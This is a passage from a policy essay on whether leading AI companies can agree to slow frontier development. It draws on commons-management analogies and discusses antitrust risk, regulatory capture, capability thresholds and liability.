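The effect depends on the kind of restraint. If American companies kept building models but released them six months later, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might not shrink at all. If the companies limited their computing power or their use of AI in research, they would lose some of their lead, but probably not all of it. These estimates come from a single ChinaTalk essay. A follower seven months behind may still be able to cause a disaster.

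### Agreeing on a rule

The best Texas shrimpers opposed a uniform quota, which would have hurt them most. A limit on how capable models may be would likewise affect the leading developers first, yet Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed one. Either they fear the danger enough to accept being held back, or they expect to meet its conditions more easily than their rivals.

Their proposals differ in important ways. Amodei wants a government agency to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He prefers this to a limit on computing power, but has not said where the thresholds should be. OpenAI would base its thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist has admitted that developers calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. OpenAI has not explained what role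 the government would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

The same rule can burden members unequally. If companies must wait 60 days before using a new model to help build the next one, the delay slows each company in proportion to how much of its research its models do. Inspection costs weigh more heavily on companies with less revenue. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, or about 0.3 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in July, but it would be a fifth of the revenue of a developer that earns $1 billion a year. Amodei wants to avoid this by applying the rules only to frontier companies, which is similar to dividing the work on a canal in proportion to land.

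The White House accord avoided these disagreements by setting no limit on how fast a company develops AI, and it has no formal means of enforcement. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists the accord's four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, internal teams that check the monitoring, outside auditors, and an independent committee of the board. Zuckerberg could sign the accord while doubting the need for a slowdown, and so could Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who disagrees with Amodei and Altman about slowing down. This resembles Barrett's finding that treaties without enforcement can attract many members only if they require little.

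### What developers and governments need from others

Head-enders on a Nepali canal shared water when they needed the tail-enders' labour. Skilled employees are in a similar position to the tail-enders, because AI companies compete to hire them and they can leave. The heads of the biggest companies endorsed a slower pace less than seven weeks after more than a thousand of these employees signed the July letter. The letter may not have caused the endorsements, since Amodei had signed it himself and the attack on Hugging Face influenced everybody.

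This source of restraint may weaken. Amodei's first reason for slowing down was that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI. If models take over most of the research, companies will need fewer of the people who might refuse to do it, much as the permanent dams in Nepal removed the need for tail-enders' labour. This is an inference from the analogy, and employees of AI companies still have influence that tail-end farmers lack, such as the attention of journalists and legislators.

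Governments can also offer developers predictable rules, which a company has a reason to prefer if it expects the government to intervene anyway. In the weeks before mid-July, the US government twice restricted or delayed access to frontier models, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In the same period, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic published similar proposals for regulation.

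Among states, the United States and China could form a very small k-group, since they had about 90 per cent of the computing power in the 2025 sample. But neither can yet check what the other is doing, and a channel for reporting incidents provides only what the reporting government chooses to share. The two governments also used different names for their talks, which the Chinese statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

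Amodei wants the United States to cooperate with China while keeping its export controls on advanced chips. Those controls leave the United States with less to offer in a pact like the one Stafford and Trager modelled. But if ChinaTalk is right that the United States could regulate its own companies without losing its lead, it may not need to offer much.

### Antitrust limits on joint restraint

Antitrust law makes it risky for AI developers to agree to slow down. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) described concern within the companies that working together on safety might attract the attention of competition authorities.

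According to the law firm Holland & Knight, American courts treat an agreement between competitors that only restricts output as illegal in itself, so a good motive is unlikely to save it. If the restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, courts weigh its benefits against its harms. An agreement to develop AI more slowly could fall into the first category. The firm thinks courts would view a promise to invest jointly in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, very differently, but such a promise would not directly slow any company down.

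On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), alleging that they had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the case rests almost entirely on public statements and does not claim that the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a legal waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs treat the first remark as proof that the companies knew the risk and the second as proof of intent. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by late October SpaceXAI was trying to separate itself from the case.

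The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, and the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already have more room for joint safety work than this dispute suggests.

Legal risk gives developers a reason to prefer regulation to an agreement among themselves. The plaintiffs point out that no government agency had compelled the companies to slow down, an argument they could not make if a law had required it. A law would also bind companies that would not join voluntarily. Amodei argued in November that self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that fails to comply could endanger the public.

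### Whether large companies are writing rules for themselves

Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape the rules meant to control them. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this in 2025, saying it was using fear to get regulation that suited it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but notes that his company, Anthropic, is currently winning the race, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. The American Conservative argues that costly rules would crush new companies and open-source models. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against using safety concerns to build a "moat" around existing companies.

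A slowdown would also save developers money, because each generation of models costs much more than the last. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that this would help investors see how the companies will become profitable. A safety agreement could therefore raise the industry's profits as a cartel does, even if its members sincerely want safety.

Amodei replies that whether regulation protects large companies depends on its content, and that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies down, as Fortune reported in August. His November proposals would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, allow states to pass stricter laws and leave companies liable for the harm they cause. The economist Alex Tabarrok adds that capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, whereas the public is watching the debate on AI. UA.News' Chinese edition reports his view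 along with a counterexample. In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress became public, and one of its main lobbyists then promised to change it, particularly the part on whether federal rules would override state laws.

Dasgupta and Beard distinguish elite control from elite capture. Large companies clearly have a great deal of control over the discussion, but whether they capture the benefits depends on details that are still missing, above all the threshold at which a company becomes subject to the rules. If the threshold rises as the frontier advances, the rules won't apply to newcomers until they have nearly caught up with the leaders. If it stays fixed, newcomers will soon have to meet the same requirements as the leaders with much less money.

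Other critics think the proposals are too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei thinks stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

### Where the comparison fails

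Farmers who manage a canal together have many seasons to learn which rules work, and the canal changes little in the meantime. AI developers have less time. Only eleven weeks passed between Amodei's two essays, and he called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. By the time developers have agreed how to measure a model and check one another, the models and the ranking of the companies may have changed. The repeated games in earlier sections assume that the same players face the same choice each round, so their critical discount factors are a poor guide to how developers will behave.

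A second difference is that developers can hide what they are training and using internally, which makes them more like farmers who share an aquifer than farmers along a canal. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could supply some of this information, but rivals will benefit only if they learn the findings and trust the evaluators. The American Conservative claims that the evaluators Amodei favours have ties to Anthropic, and a company that pays its own evaluator invites the same suspicion.

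The threat of future punishment also stops deterring developers if one of them can win permanently. The first company to build AI that improves itself quickly might get so far ahead that its rivals could not punish it for breaking an agreement. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* quotes OpenAI as wanting many companies to succeed "rather than a race in which one company should emerge as the sole winner", but that does not settle whether the technology will allow it.

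Finally, much of the harm from a careless AI developer would fall on people outside the group. Hugging Face, for example, was not one of the companies racing to build frontier models and took no part in the test that led to the attack on it. By contrast, fishers who empty a bay bear most of the loss themselves, so an agreement that is good for them usually protects the bay as well.

Suppose a slowdown would cost developers a total of 10 and prevent an expected loss of 100, of which they would bear only 5. Even if they trusted one another and could enforce any agreement, they would refuse to slow down, because they would lose 10 to save 5. If liability raised their share of the loss to 20, the slowdown would be worthwhile for them. The White House's new task force on AI is considering how existing liability laws could apply to these companies.
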